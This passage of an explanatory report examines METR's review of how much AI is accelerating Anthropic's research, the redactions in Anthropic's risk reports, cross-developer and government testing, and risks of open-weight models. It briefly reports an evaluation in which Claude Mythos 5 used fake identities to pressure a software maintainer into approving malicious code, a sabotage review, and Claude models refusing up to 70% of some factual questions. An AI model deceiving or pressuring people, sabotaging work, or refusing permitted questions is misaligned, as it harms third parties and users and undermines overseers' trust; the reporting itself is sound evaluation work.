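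| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its old speed, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The starting date can greatly affect this kind of calculation. In a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic got a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster period began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. METR had half a year more data, so its figure should be more stable.

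Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between these scores and ordinary work is uncertain.

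METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice that rate. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but staff told METR of "signs of life".

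### What outsiders cannot check

To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could list what it had seen but not describe it. The list includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can examine the benchmark calculation but not most of the case for the conclusion. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone planning ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it too.

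Even METR reached no conclusion about how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway.

Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's judgement and independence. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

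Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. She tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, but the redactions left her to guess at much of it. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

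Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so tripling their speed doesn't triple the rate of discovery. In Cotra's simple model, the rate rises with the square root of the labour speed-up, so algorithms would improve three times as fast only if researchers worked nine times as fast. With other reasonable assumptions, the required speed-up is between four and nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

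In April, however, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which suggests a figure of about 40. Cotra's ten and Anthropic's 40 are both rough, but they imply very different timelines for how soon AI could speed up research further. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might help researchers choose between them.

### Two versions of one risk report

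The difference between what insiders and outsiders knew is clearest in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

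The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. This mattered because two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

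Anthropic's February report also relied heavily on private evidence from internal tests and a staff survey, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### What outsiders learn anyway

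Attentive readers of public documents could learn nearly as much as METR about the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's report, and that the card for a Haiku model included an estimate of about 1.7. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised this to 1.9. Those models mattered to the argument because, with only public models, one could still claim that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

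Outside reviewers can make a company's own documents more useful even when the reviewers publish little evidence. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR redacted some details and long extracts of the model's reasoning from its own evaluation of GPT-5, but Sato, of METR, wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions.

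Developers testing each other's models would address Mowshowitz's complaint that companies mostly run their detailed tests on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

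Each company had a reason to look hard for the other's faults and knew how to run its own tests properly. But they published the results on 27 August, 20 days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All the models were also already public, so neither company learned from the exchange what the other would release next.

**Government evaluations** don't depend on a rival's cooperation, and they can test closed and open models on the same tasks, as AISI did. They can also reveal behaviour that customers are unlikely to find. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account. The value of these evaluations to outsiders depends on publication, and the US government has released little about its own pre-release testing.

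Rivals can learn a good deal from **public releases**, even when the developer explains nothing. A release shows that something is possible, and rivals can look for their own way to do it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a leading developer's model, a technique called *distillation*, or hire that developer's staff. SwiftAlerts reported that in one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

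Academic researchers gain much less from these routes. They can't hire a leading developer's chief scientists, and a paper on an open model may describe abilities that closed models had four to seven months earlier. Publication delays add to that lag.

### The security case for withholding

Releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities also carries risks, because its developer can't enforce safeguards or take the model back once people have downloaded it. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

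Keeping a model such as Mythos Preview from the public therefore gives software makers time to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, roughly four to seven months if open models need that long to match it. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves them less time, The Decoder reports. The argument for withholding is strongest for the model itself and for details of particular flaws. Outsiders can learn how capable the model is without getting either.

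Secrecy about research methods is harder to judge. If faster AI research is dangerous, instructions for speeding it up are dangerous too, and Anthropic would be right to keep them from competitors. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision to redact.

Companies can sometimes share more than they usually have. A month after METR's report, for example, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. For material that would help competitors, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full METR report. Legislators could then question the evidence without giving it to rivals, if they kept it secret and had experts who could interpret it. The division of computing power between safety and capabilities seems easier to publish, since a single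 percentage would do very little to help a competitor train a better model.
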